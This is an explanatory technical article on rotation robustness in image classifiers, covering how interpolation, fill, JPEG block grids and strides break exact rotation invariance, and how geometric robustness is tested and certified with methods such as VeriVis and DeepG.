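In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested whether cropping explains why image classifiers fail on rotated pictures. They tried 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier got it right at every angle. They then repeated the test with new classifiers, trained and tested on pictures with enough black padding to prevent any cropping.

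| Data set | Unrotated, usual frame | Worst angle, usual frame | Unrotated, black canvas | Worst angle, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.6% | 24.7% | 91.8% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 76.0% | 45.0% | 73.6% | 23.8% |

Keeping the corners did not help, so their loss cannot be the main cause of the mistakes. Accuracy at the worst angle was lower on the canvas, possibly because the canvas makes the picture's tilted outline visible and these classifiers had seen only upright outlines in training.

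The type of fill also affects a classifier's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a classifier with black fill and tested it with reflected fill, or vice versa. Choosing one of the two fills at random for each training image largely prevented this drop.

### How borders and pixel patterns reveal the angle

The empty triangles in a rotated square image show how far it has turned, up to a quarter turn. This is a problem when researchers train a network to predict the angle from a picture's content, because the network can use the triangles instead.

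In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018), Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis avoided the problem by using only quarter turns. They trained a network to predict whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that it would learn about objects without human labels. A program can make these turns by swapping rows with columns and flipping the image, which leaves no easily detectable artefacts. To solve the task, the network has to recognise things such as heads and eyes, and their usual orientation.

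Gidaris and colleagues also tried all eight multiples of 45 degrees. For the four new angles, they kept only the central square to exclude empty areas, which "can easily indicate the image rotation". A classifier built on the learned features then reached 88.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.1 percent for quarter turns. They suggest that the eight angles are harder to tell apart and that the extra turns may leave visible artefacts. The difference is small, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Cropping an image turned by 45 degrees also discards half of it.

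*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) tested the effect of the border directly by training networks to estimate the angle of a rotated photograph, once with the empty areas cropped away and once with black fill. With black fill, one network's average error fell from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees, while another's stayed practically the same, at 1.23 and 1.24 degrees. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The improved network's cropped runs had a standard deviation of 0.53 degrees, so the gain is suggestive but not certain.

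Cropping does not remove every clue to the rotation, because interpolation leaves a pattern in the pixels. If a photograph has random noise of equal strength at every pixel, bilinear interpolation with fractions a and b multiplies the noise variance by (1 − 2a(1 − a))(1 − 2b(1 − b)). This factor is 1 at a pixel centre and ¼ midway between four pixels. With each step along an output row, the sampled point in the original moves by cos θ pixels along one axis and sin θ along the other, so the noise gets stronger and weaker at regular intervals. At 10 degrees, these intervals are about 66 and 5.8 pixels, which is enough to work out the angle. A quarter turn leaves no such pattern, because every sampled point is a pixel centre.

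Forensic tools use periodic patterns of this kind to find altered photographs. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm that detects regular correlations between interpolated pixels and infers the form of resampling from them. JPEG compression can interfere with this detection because it encodes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave their own periodic grid. According to *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018), adding noise before the analysis helps detect resampling in JPEG images.

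When a program rotates a JPEG photograph, the faint JPEG block grid turns with the picture and can itself reveal the rotation. Woehrer found that some networks trained on a large photo collection had learned to use this grid to estimate the rotation. One had an average error of 2.84 degrees, but when he saved the same rotated test images once more as JPEGs, the error rose to 24.45 degrees. Saving them had added a new, upright grid, and about three quarters of the network's estimates were then within 2 degrees of a quarter turn.

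Two further tests confirmed the cause. Woehrer first gave this network rotated images of pure noise, which have no right way up. By chance, 11.1 percent of its answers should fall within 5 degrees of the true angle, ignoring quarter turns. The share was 12.9 percent for noise without a JPEG grid, but 96.1 percent for noise that he had saved at low JPEG quality before rotating it. In the second test, he stamped photographs with a grid tilted 20 degrees from their content. The two networks he tested used the grid for the exact angle, following it in 97 percent of cases, but used the content for the rough orientation, choosing the correct quarter turn about 90 percent of the time.

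Networks that chose among 360 one-degree bins relied heavily on the shortcut, but those that predicted the angle as a continuous quantity hardly used it. With only 1,474 training photographs, the shortcut made little difference to any of the networks.

Re-saving every training image as a JPEG after rotation largely solved the problem. In the test with conflicting angles, at most 6 percent of the answers then followed the grid. This figure excludes networks that failed to train and the simplest design, which predicts the angle as a single number. The best configuration had an average error of 3.76 degrees, which is worse than the 2.84 degrees achieved with the help of the grid but reflects what the network could work out from the picture.

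## Measurements on images and on rotation-equivariant networks

An experiment that rotates its test images measures both how the network responds to rotation and how the rotation damaged the images. The simplest way to see the damage is to examine the images without the network.

### Repeated rotations of a photograph

Guihéneuf, who proved that long sequences of digitized rotations generally lose almost all pixels, also repeatedly rotated a photograph in ordinary image-editing software, which left it heavily blurred. The theorem does not cover this loss of detail, because the software interpolates instead of moving whole pixels.

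Repeated rotation is an old test for interpolation methods. After a full circle the result should equal the original, so any difference is an error. Blu and colleagues used 15 turns of 24 degrees to compare ordinary linear interpolation with a version that shifts the sample positions by about a fifth of a pixel. The shifted version was clearly more accurate, and came close to a cubic method that needs more computation. The theorem about averaging does not apply to the shifted version, because it first sharpens the picture with a filter that has negative weights.

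The random-walk model gives a rough estimate of how much contrast ordinary linear interpolation loses in this test. After the 15 turns, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 88 percent of its contrast, one that repeats every 10 pixels keeps about 61 percent, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps about 4 percent. After a single turn, these patterns keep about 99, 97 and 81 percent, respectively.

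The test checks only whether the original picture comes back, so a program that ignored the angle and never rotated anything would get a perfect score. The Kravchuk rotations also return the original exactly, although the intermediate pictures contain ripples. A fair comparison therefore also has to look at the picture after a single rotation.

### A control without a network

Schlesinger and colleagues used a single rotation to test a network layer designed for 16 angles, spaced 22.5 degrees apart. They compared 128 handwritten digits, each 29 by 29 pixels, with their rotated copies, both as raw pixels and as outputs of the layer. If the raw pixels differ, the layer cannot be responsible for all of the difference in its outputs.

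Their similarity score, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), does not compare an image with its own rotated copy directly. It compares the relations between images:

1. Subtract the average image from every image in the set.
2. For each pair of images i and j, multiply their values pixel by pixel and add up the products. This gives a table of similarities, K(i, j).
3. Do the same for the rotated images, which gives a second table, L(i, j).
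4. Compare the two tables with the formula

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. A quarter turn rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, so no sum in step 2 changes and the score is exactly 1. The following table shows how far the score is from 1. Each row also covers angles that differ from the listed angle by a multiple of 90°.

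| Rotation | Raw pixels | Layer's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00032 |
| 45° | 0.00013 | 0.00054 |
| 67.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00026 |

On average, the layer's error was about three times that of the raw pixels. On a grid of 57 by 57 pixels, the raw-pixel error at 22.5 and 45 degrees was zero to five decimal places, and the layer's error had fallen to 0.00004 and 0.00005. On a grid of 113 by 113 pixels, both errors were zero to five places. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the errors at these angles come from sampling, not the model.

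That conclusion fits the numbers, but it may not hold beyond simple shapes. On a finer grid, a digit's stroke spans more pixels, so brightness changes less from one pixel to the next. A photograph from a sharper camera may instead contain new detail as fine as the new pixels. The control also does not explain the factor of three. The layer may amplify the errors in its input, or it may add its own, since its filters also have to fit on a square grid.

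The much larger departure between the 16 angles, up to 0.04, does belong to the design, which offers no guarantee there.

Rotation can do considerable damage even when the raw-pixel values are tiny. If a rotation halved the contrast of every image, both tables would still be proportional and the score would stay at 1. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this with 256 digits and a rotation of about 114.6 degrees. They measured the equivariance error as the distance between the output for the rotated image and the correctly rotated output, divided by the size of that correctly rotated output. The error was 13.4 percent, while CKA differed from 1 by only 0.0006. Interpolation changes every value a little but leaves the similarities between images almost unchanged.

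### Four meanings of exact invariance

With these measurements in mind, the phrase "exactly rotation invariant" can mean at least four things:

| Claim: the output stays the same for | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The four quarter turns of any stored array | A proof, provided every layer fits the grid |
| Every rotation of a continuous picture, before sampling | A proof about idealized layers |
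| A stored image and one rotated copy, within a stated error | A measurement on particular images with particular software |
| Every stored array at every angle | With bilinear interpolation and black fill on an even-sided grid, only a constant classifier can do this |

Papers on network architecture usually prove one of the first two claims in the table, or the corresponding claim about equivariance. Cohen and Welling's proof concerns quarter turns of arrays. Proofs that cover every angle generally treat the image as continuous, so they support conclusions about the program only if someone also bounds or measures the effect of sampling.

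*Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* proves that a method for separating an object from its background is exactly equivariant at every angle for smooth continuous pictures. The experiment used 15 photographs cropped to 48 by 48 pixels. It compared the object's outline in the rotated photograph with the rotated outline from the original, and measured the mismatch as 1 minus the ratio of overlap to combined area. The mismatch was zero at 0 and 90 degrees but reached 0.256 near 45 degrees. A variant that links each pixel only to its horizontal and vertical neighbours reached 0.371.

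The paper also bounds the effect of sampling by a quantity proportional to the pixel spacing times |sin θ|. This bound rests on an assumption about the error of the pixel calculations rather than on a derivation from the method. It also depends on the angle in the wrong way, because |sin θ| is largest at 90 degrees, where the grid causes no error.

### What pixel spacing can and cannot repair

Two recent error bounds seem to lead to different conclusions about whether a finer grid brings a program closer to the continuous theorem, because they rest on different assumptions about the image.

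Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, study networks that turn one kind of picture into another, such as a daytime street scene into a night scene. They first prove that their layers are exactly equivariant for continuous pictures. For sampled pictures with pixel spacing h, they bound the equivariance error by

C₁ ‖w − w*‖ + C₂ h².

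The first term appears because the network can learn a stretched version of rotation, which suits objects seen at a slant. The parameters w describe the learned stretch, and w* describes the stretch that best fits the data. If both describe ordinary rotation, only C₂h² remains, so halving the pixel spacing cuts the bound to a quarter.

A continuous layer multiplies the image by a filter and integrates over an area, which is exactly equivariant. The program instead adds up products at the grid points. If brightness and filter values change smoothly, the difference between the sum and the integral shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, which is why the equivariance error does too.

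The proof assumes that the underlying picture has bounded brightness, slope and curvature. It also assumes that the rotated image comes from sampling the smooth picture again, as if photographing the scene with a turned camera, so it does not cover a program that rotates the stored array. For a smooth picture f, bilinear interpolation adds an error of at most h²/8 times the sum of the largest values of |∂²f/∂x²| and |∂²f/∂y²|, so this error also shrinks with the square of the spacing h. At a sharp edge, however, these second derivatives are unbounded, and neither error bound applies.

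*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* gives a bound that holds for any array, however rough. The bound uses Δ(g), which measures how badly interpolation breaks the composition law for a transformation g. A value in a transformed image can be looked up directly in the original, or the whole image can be transformed and stored first, and the value interpolated from the stored values. Δ(g) is the largest difference between the weights that the two methods give to any source pixel.

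A half-pixel shift along a row shows how large Δ can be. Suppose the row has the values p₀, p₁ and p₂. A direct lookup at position 1 returns p₁. If the program first stores the shifted values (p₀ + p₁)/2 and (p₁ + p₂)/2, then interpolates midway between them, it returns (p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂)/4. The weight on p₁ drops from 1 to ½, so Δ is at least ½.

For a rotation R followed by a shift t, the bound on a layer's equivariance error is

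C (Δ(t, R) + Δ(R) + n^(−α)) Σ‖f(y)‖,

where the sum runs over all pixels y. The number n counts the directions in which the layer samples its filters, and α describes the smoothness of the interpolation. It is 1 for linear interpolation and 0 for nearest-neighbour lookup, where more directions do not help.

This formula does not include the pixel spacing. At a fixed angle, Δ(R) is the same on every grid, because some array always has detail as fine as its pixels. The results are consistent because a finer grid helps with a given smooth scene but not with the worst possible array. The formula is more useful for identifying the causes of error than for estimating its size, since C is unspecified and the sum grows with the number of bright pixels.

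In three dimensions, the filter's directions can introduce errors even when the pixels do not. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* spaces these directions like lines of latitude and longitude on a globe. A quarter turn about the vertical axis maps this pattern onto itself if the number of longitudes is a multiple of four, but a quarter turn about a horizontal axis generally does not, because it moves the poles to the equator.

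Neither bound explains how well networks perform on actual tasks. Tan and colleagues tested a standard network that converts daytime pictures to nighttime ones. Building in rotations lowered its FID score, a distance between generated and real pictures, from 43.5 to 38.7 with a quarter of the parameters. Adding the learned stretch lowered it to 36.9. These networks use only quarter turns as their basic rotations, so the results support building symmetry into a network but do not test the bound at other angles.

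### Networks with four, eight and twelve rotations

Zaheer and colleagues repeated the first-layer comparison in the last layer before classification, using 1,024 test images for each data set. The table gives the mean absolute difference over all angles in the network's set except 0 degrees.

| Images | Rotations in the set | Average error | Average without quarter turns | Same label after rotation |
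|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 4 | 0.000015 | – | 100% |
| Rotated digits | 8 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 99.4% |
| Rotated digits | 12 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.000019 | – | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.076 | 100% |
| Tissue images | 4 | 0.000044 | – | 100% |
| Tissue images | 8 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 99.7% |

The fourth column is calculated from the published averages. A set of eight rotations has seven besides 0 degrees, and three of those are quarter turns with practically no error, so the average over the other four is 7/4 of the published figure. The published spread for the digits, 0.0161, supports this reading because it is almost exactly what three zeros and four values of 0.033 would produce.

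The same correction raises the first-layer error for digits from 0.0013 to 0.0022. The last layer's error is about 15 times as large, but this does not prove that the network magnifies the error, because the measure is an absolute difference and values in the last layer may be larger. Label changes are easier to interpret. With eight rotations, about six in every thousand digits changed their label when rotated.

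Zaheer and colleagues ran the same test on two other designs. Convolutional networks in the style of Cohen and Welling had an error of 0.021 on digits with eight rotations, close to the new network's 0.019. On CIFAR-10 their error was about half that of the new network, but they kept the same label for 94.7 percent of images, compared with 100 percent for the new network. A smaller difference in the features therefore does not guarantee more stable labels.

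The second comparison used an ordinary vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its design does not account for rotation, and Zaheer and colleagues did not train it on rotated copies for this test. Its error on digits was already 0.31 at quarter turns, and it kept the same label for only 84 percent of images.

Finally, they rotated images by random angles and flipped half of them. Across the data sets, the new networks kept the same label for 97 percent of images and the ordinary transformer for 85 percent. Networks with eight rotations kept it for 96.1 percent, slightly below the 97.2 percent for four, and those with twelve kept it for 99.9 percent. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of rotations either. On rotated digits, it was 98.7 percent with four rotations, 99.0 percent with twelve and 98.9 percent with sixteen.

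### How one pixel can break a quarter turn

Even a network built only for quarter turns can lose its exactness when it shrinks the image. Most image networks do this in several layers by moving a small window across the image in steps of two or more pixels and keeping one number for each position. The step size is called the stride. Edixhoven (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derived a simple rule for when such a layer respects quarter turns. If the image is i pixels wide, the window k pixels wide and the stride s, the condition is

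(i − k) mod s = 0,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. Any border added to the image counts as part of its width.

The program places the first window in the upper left corner. If the remainder is not zero, the last window doesn't reach the right and lower edges, so a strip of pixels is left unread. A quarter turn moves this strip to another side, but the program still starts from the upper left, so its windows cover different groups of pixels. If the remainder is zero, the windows reach from edge to edge, and a quarter turn maps their positions onto one another.

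Edixhoven illustrates this with a five-by-five array containing the numbers 0 to 24 in reading order. The layer keeps the largest number in each two-by-two block of pixels. Here (5 − 2) mod 2 = 1, so the rule fails. The layer returns 6, 8, 16 and 18 for the original array, but four different numbers, 21, 11, 23 and 13, for the array turned clockwise.

He then trained a small network to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90 degrees, which an exactly invariant network cannot do. The network had one convolution with a three-pixel window and a stride of two. It learned to distinguish the two perfectly when the images were 32 pixels wide, but could not tell them apart when they were 33 pixels wide.

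Common image sizes break the rule. ResNet-18, a widely used network, halves an image five times, and the usual input of 224 pixels breaks the rule at the first step. An input of 225 pixels would shrink to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and satisfy the rule each time. Tan and colleagues resized their photographs to 256 pixels and treated the usual shrinking steps as rotation equivariant, but 256 pixels also breaks the rule when the window is three pixels and the stride is two.

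Networks seem to use the loophole during training. Edixhoven trained a version of ResNet-18 built for quarter turns on 224-pixel photographs. After he lowered the learning rate at the thirtieth pass through the data, the equivariance error fell in most of the network but rose sharply in the last stage. The error also grew in a network trained on tissue images, whose orientation carries no information. His error measure is not scaled by the size of the features, so part of the rise may only reflect larger feature values.

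Exactness matters most at orientations missing from the training data. Edixhoven trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones, with inputs of 27, 28 and 29 pixels. The 28-pixel version, the only one that satisfied the rule, was clearly more accurate on rotated digits than the other two, and its results varied less between runs. He also found that the choice of border strongly affected performance at unseen angles, but could not explain why.

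When training and test images had the same range of orientations, exactness brought little benefit:

| Data set | Exact at quarter turns | Not exact | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright digits | 97.7% | 98.4–98.5% | 98.5% |
| Rotated digits | 96.9% | 96.9% | 91.6% |
| Flowers | 86.7% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| Tissue images | 87.4% | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 69.1% |
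| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 93.1% |

On upright digits, exact invariance lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Edixhoven suggests that the digits 6 and 9 are part of the reason, since a half turn makes one look like the other. Orientation can also be a useful clue in upright photographs, and a network that breaks its symmetry can use it.

The rule also fits the errors that Zaheer and colleagues' network makes on quarter turns when it uses a stride of two. The error in its last layer was about 0.043, compared with 0.000044 without that stride. The network still gave the same label for 99.5 percent of images.

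### Aliasing inside networks

A layer can satisfy Edixhoven's rule and still handle other angles badly. If it keeps only every second value, it halves the highest frequency the grid can represent. Patterns too fine for the new grid turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. The false pattern depends on how the fine one lies on the grid, so it does not simply rotate with the image.

Schlesinger and colleagues measured this in a network's outputs for a rotation of 114.6 degrees. Keeping only some of the values raised the equivariance error from 13.4 to 21.7 percent. Blurring the outputs beforehand limited the error to 15.3 percent, avoiding almost four fifths of the increase. CKA stayed between 0.9989 and 0.9995 throughout and was lowest for the blurred version, so it did not reflect the increase in error or the benefit of blurring.

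Karras and colleagues' image generator already used such filters, and *Alias-Free Convnets* applied similar ideas to classifiers. But filtering removes fine detail, and a network cannot recover frequencies that the test image lost before reaching the first layer.

### Separating the network's error from the test's

Whether an error belongs to the network depends on what else in the experiment had to resample:

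| Test | Resampling by the test itself | What the error reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Edixhoven, quarter turns | None | The network's own loss of equivariance |
| Zaheer and colleagues, quarter turns | None | The network's error, including rounding in its arithmetic |
| Zaheer and colleagues, odd multiples of 45° | Input image and reference output | A mixture of test and network |
| Schlesinger and colleagues, raw pixels | Input image | The test's damage, as far as CKA detects it |
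| *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra*, between quarter turns | Input image and reference outline | A mixture of test and method |

Zaheer and colleagues attribute the errors at 45 degrees to interpolation of the input. This is plausible, because two different designs had similar errors on digits and both were almost exact at quarter turns. But both designs also have to place rotated filters on a square grid, so some of the error could come from the networks themselves. Subtracting the raw-pixel error would not separate the two sources, because a network can amplify or suppress a small change in its input.

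The problem also affects very small rotations. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a measure that Nate Gruver and colleagues proposed in 2023, based on the Lie derivative, which is the rate at which the equivariance error starts to grow as the angle increases from zero. With bilinear interpolation, a tiny rotation mixes in a neighbouring pixel in proportion to the angle. The rate then depends on the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which for fine patterns can be far from the slope of the image at the pixel itself.

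Computing the measure also requires knowing how the output should change. In practice, it assumes that the features either stay the same or rotate like an image, but in some equivariant networks the features also mix with one another. For example, if a filter detects brightness changes from left to right, rotating the image by a half turn rotates the map of the filter's outputs too, but also changes the sign of every value. A test that ignores the sign change gives a large error even though the output changed exactly as it should.

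Point clouds reveal this fault without any interference from interpolation. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks on them, with lower values meaning closer agreement with rotation:

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
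| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. A perfectly equivariant network would score 1 if its features rotated like vectors while the test expected them to stay fixed, because a vector's tip moves by the vector's own length per radian. The untrained network scores well because its output hardly responds to its input. CKA ranks all four networks correctly here, although it misses much of the damage that interpolation causes in images.

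Using an image generator can also remove part of the test's error. Karras and colleagues' generator starts from a sum of waves instead of a pixel image, so the test can rotate the input exactly at any angle. The test only has to resample the finished picture, which serves as the reference.

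## Defining the set of rotated images that a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. If the set is "this image, rotated by up to 30 degrees", its members depend on the program that rotates the image. Two programs can produce sets that share only the unrotated image, so the claim "robust to rotations up to 30 degrees" is incomplete unless it specifies the program.

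### The choices that fix the set

A threat model is a precise statement of the altered inputs that a system should withstand. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a stored image x, chooses an angle α from a permitted set S and obtains the array φ(x, α). The classifier h withstands the attack if h(φ(x, α)) = h(x) for every α in S. The attacker controls only the angle, so the definition of φ has to settle everything else:

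| Choice | What the statement has to specify |
|---|---|
| Reference image | The stored array that the program rotates |
| Angle range | Every real angle between two limits, or a list of angles |
| Centre | The point that stays fixed, to a fraction of a pixel |
| Interpolation | Nearest-neighbour, bilinear or another method |
| Fill and crop | The values in the empty corners and the size of the output frame |
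| Order of steps | Whether resizing and rounding to 8 bits come before or after the turn |
| Number of turns | One rotation of the reference image, or several in a row |

The reference image belongs on the list because each of these proofs deals with a single image. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) call a classifier "locally safe" if it passes for a given image and "globally safe" if it passes for all images, which is much harder to achieve. A published certification rate is the share of test images for which a local proof succeeded, so it guarantees nothing about other photographs. Fischer and colleagues point out that a proof for a rotated photograph does not cover even the original.

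The order of rotating and resizing can change the shapes in an image. If a program rotates a 4-by-3 photograph and then squeezes it into a square, the content is slanted in a way that no rotation of the squeezed photograph reproduces.

The statement must also define what counts as success. Li and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, even if it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues require the correct label at every angle. Pei and colleagues also consider looser conditions, such as requiring the new label to be among the k labels the classifier ranked highest for the original image.

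### An example with nine pixels

Suppose that a three-by-three image has the value 200 at (1, 0), the middle of the right side, and 0 everywhere else, and that a certificate covers every image produced by rotating it once about the centre pixel, by any angle between −30 and 30 degrees, with bilinear interpolation, black fill and no rounding. The table shows the result of a 25-degree counterclockwise rotation by this procedure, then with one choice changed at a time.

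| Procedure | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 104.7 | 69.3 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 105 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Edge pixels repeated as fill | 104.7 | 103.3 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Two turns of 12.5° | 117.0 | 53.4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Centre half a pixel down and to the left | 59.3 | 78.5 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

All five altered results lie outside the certified set. In that set, a turn of size θ in either direction gives the pixel (1, 0) the value 200 cos θ (1 − sin θ). This value falls as θ grows, so it determines θ, which determines the other pixels. A value of 117.0 requires a turn of about 21.7 degrees, and a counterclockwise turn of that size puts 61.8 at (1, 1) instead of 53.4. A value of 200 is possible only at 0 degrees, where (1, 1) is black. The centre pixel is its own donor at every angle, so it can never hold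 24.4.

The rounded array lies just outside the set. Getting 105 at (1, 0) requires a rotation of 24.9 degrees, which gives 69.1 at (1, 1) instead of 69. A difference this small will rarely change a classifier's answer, but the proof does not rule out such a change. The larger differences matter in practice because classifiers trained with one fill lose accuracy when tested with another.

### Turning the camera instead of the image

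When someone turns a camera, its sensor samples the scene again. The new photograph has no interpolation blur, its corners show parts of the scene that the first photograph missed, and its noise is different. It is therefore generally outside the set of images that a program can make by rotating the first photograph.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* comes closer to this case by varying the camera's position and direction. If the camera only turns about its own centre, a point in the first photograph moves according to the matrix KRK⁻¹, where R describes the turn and K contains the focal length and the principal point, where the viewing axis meets the image. This holds for any scene. If the camera also changes position, the method requires a flat subject, such as a traffic sign or a road marking. When the camera rolls about its viewing axis, the formula reduces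 to an ordinary rotation about the principal point, which need not be the middle of the frame.

The method uses the geometry of a real camera, but it still computes pixel values by bilinear interpolation of the stored photograph, with black or some other padding where the photograph has no data. It also assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. Its proofs therefore cover simulated photographs. To extend them to real photographs, someone would have to bound the difference between simulated and real images and show that the classifier tolerates it.

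### Searching for a failure

The easiest way to test a claim of robustness is to look for a counterexample. Engstrom and colleagues combined their 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees with 25 shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width to make 775 altered versions of each image. They compared this grid with searches that needed less computation. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier still got right.

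| Data set | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random changes | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Gradient search starts at a random angle and shift and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest. It works well for finding small changes to individual pixel values that fool a classifier, but with rotations and shifts it often got stuck. On photographs it lowered accuracy about as much as a single random angle and shift did, so a classifier that resists it may still be easy to fool.

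These tests used black fill. On the enlarged black canvas, grid accuracy was still only 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised grid accuracy to 95.8 percent on MNIST and 58.9 percent on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9 percent on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues then trained on the worst of ten random changes to each image and took a vote among the classifier's predictions on several randomly altered copies of each input. Together, these changes raised grid accuracy to 98 percent on MNIST, 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet.

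Even the full grid's angles are two degrees apart. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled the ImageNet classifier, they found separate intervals, with correctly classified angles between them. A classifier can therefore be right at two neighbouring grid angles and wrong somewhere between them. Grid accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy over the whole range, and adding angles to the grid can lower it but never raise it.

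Later methods choose their test points more selectively. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests the middle of each region of angles and other parameters, then subdivides the regions most likely to contain the worst case. It proves that bilinear resampling changes an image at a bounded rate as each parameter varies, but its search does not require a value for the bound. Without one, a search that stops after finitely many tests cannot rule out a failure between them. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, estimate such a rate during the search. They acknowledge that the search may settle on a local minimum, in which case it can wrongly report that the network is robust.

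Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, rotated pictures in a fixed sequence and checked whether the model Gemma-3 kept describing the same people and scene. Rotation caused failures, but the thesis reports that further training on rotated images fully corrected them. It calls the resulting model rotation-invariant, but testing a finite set of rotations cannot establish invariance at all angles. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open-source models on rotated objects. The models correctly identified whether an object had turned in 84.2 percent of cases, but judged how far it had turned at close to chance level.

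### Checking every possible image

With nearest-neighbour lookup, a range of angles produces only finitely many different images, so a search can prove that a classifier passes on all of them. In the three-by-three example, a small turn leaves every lookup unchanged. At about 24.3 degrees the lookups for the corners move to neighbouring pixels, and nothing else changes until 30 degrees. Angles from −29 to 29 degrees therefore produce at most three images, one for small turns and one for larger turns in each direction. A classifier that passes on these three images passes at every angle in the range.

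VeriVis, a system by Pei and colleagues, works on full-sized images. It computes the critical angles, at which some pixel's rounded position changes, and tests one angle for each distinct rotated image. It does not need access to the network's internals, so it can also test commercial services.

For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, an image 100 pixels wide has at most 8,370 critical angles, one 224 pixels wide has 95,496, and one 299 pixels wide has 225,552. Pei and colleagues prove that the number grows at most as the fourth power of the width, or the square of the pixel count. Their counts grow more slowly, roughly as the cube of the width, which agrees with Nouvel and Rémila's bound for digitized rotations.

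Checking this range of up to 2 degrees in either direction took an average of 714.5 seconds per image for VGG-19, a network with 224-pixel inputs. Over ten test images, an average of 25,308 rotated versions per image changed the network's answer. A range of 30 degrees in either direction has about 15 times as many critical angles, so checking it would take roughly three hours per image.

With bilinear interpolation, even a one-degree range contains infinitely many arrays, because the value 200 cos θ (1 − sin θ) changes with every small change of angle, so the arrays cannot all be listed. Rounding to 8 bits makes the number finite, but a new image still appears whenever any pixel's rounded value changes. If a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes by ten brightness levels for each pixel of movement, rotations of up to 2 degrees would produce about nine million different images, almost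 a hundred times as many as with nearest-neighbour lookup. Fischer and colleagues consider enumeration infeasible for bilinear interpolation.

### DeepG: enclosing the images between straight lines

Instead of listing the images, a program can enclose them in a simpler set and prove that the classifier is right on all of it. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, do this with a system called DeepG. It splits the angle range into pieces and bounds each pixel's value on each piece between two straight lines, one below and one above. They illustrate the lower line with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees) and pixel values from 0 to 1:

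1. **Sample.** DeepG rotates the image by a few angles in the piece. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. **Fit a line.** Among all lines that stay at or below the samples, DeepG finds the one with the smallest average gap, here 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line may still be too high between the samples. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, although no pixel value exceeds 1.
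3. **Correct the line.** DeepG computes how far the line can rise above the true value anywhere in the piece. The answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is a valid lower bound at every angle in the piece.
4. **Verify the network.** DeepG passes the lines for all pixels to a network verifier, which computes bounds on the output of each layer from bounds on its input. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

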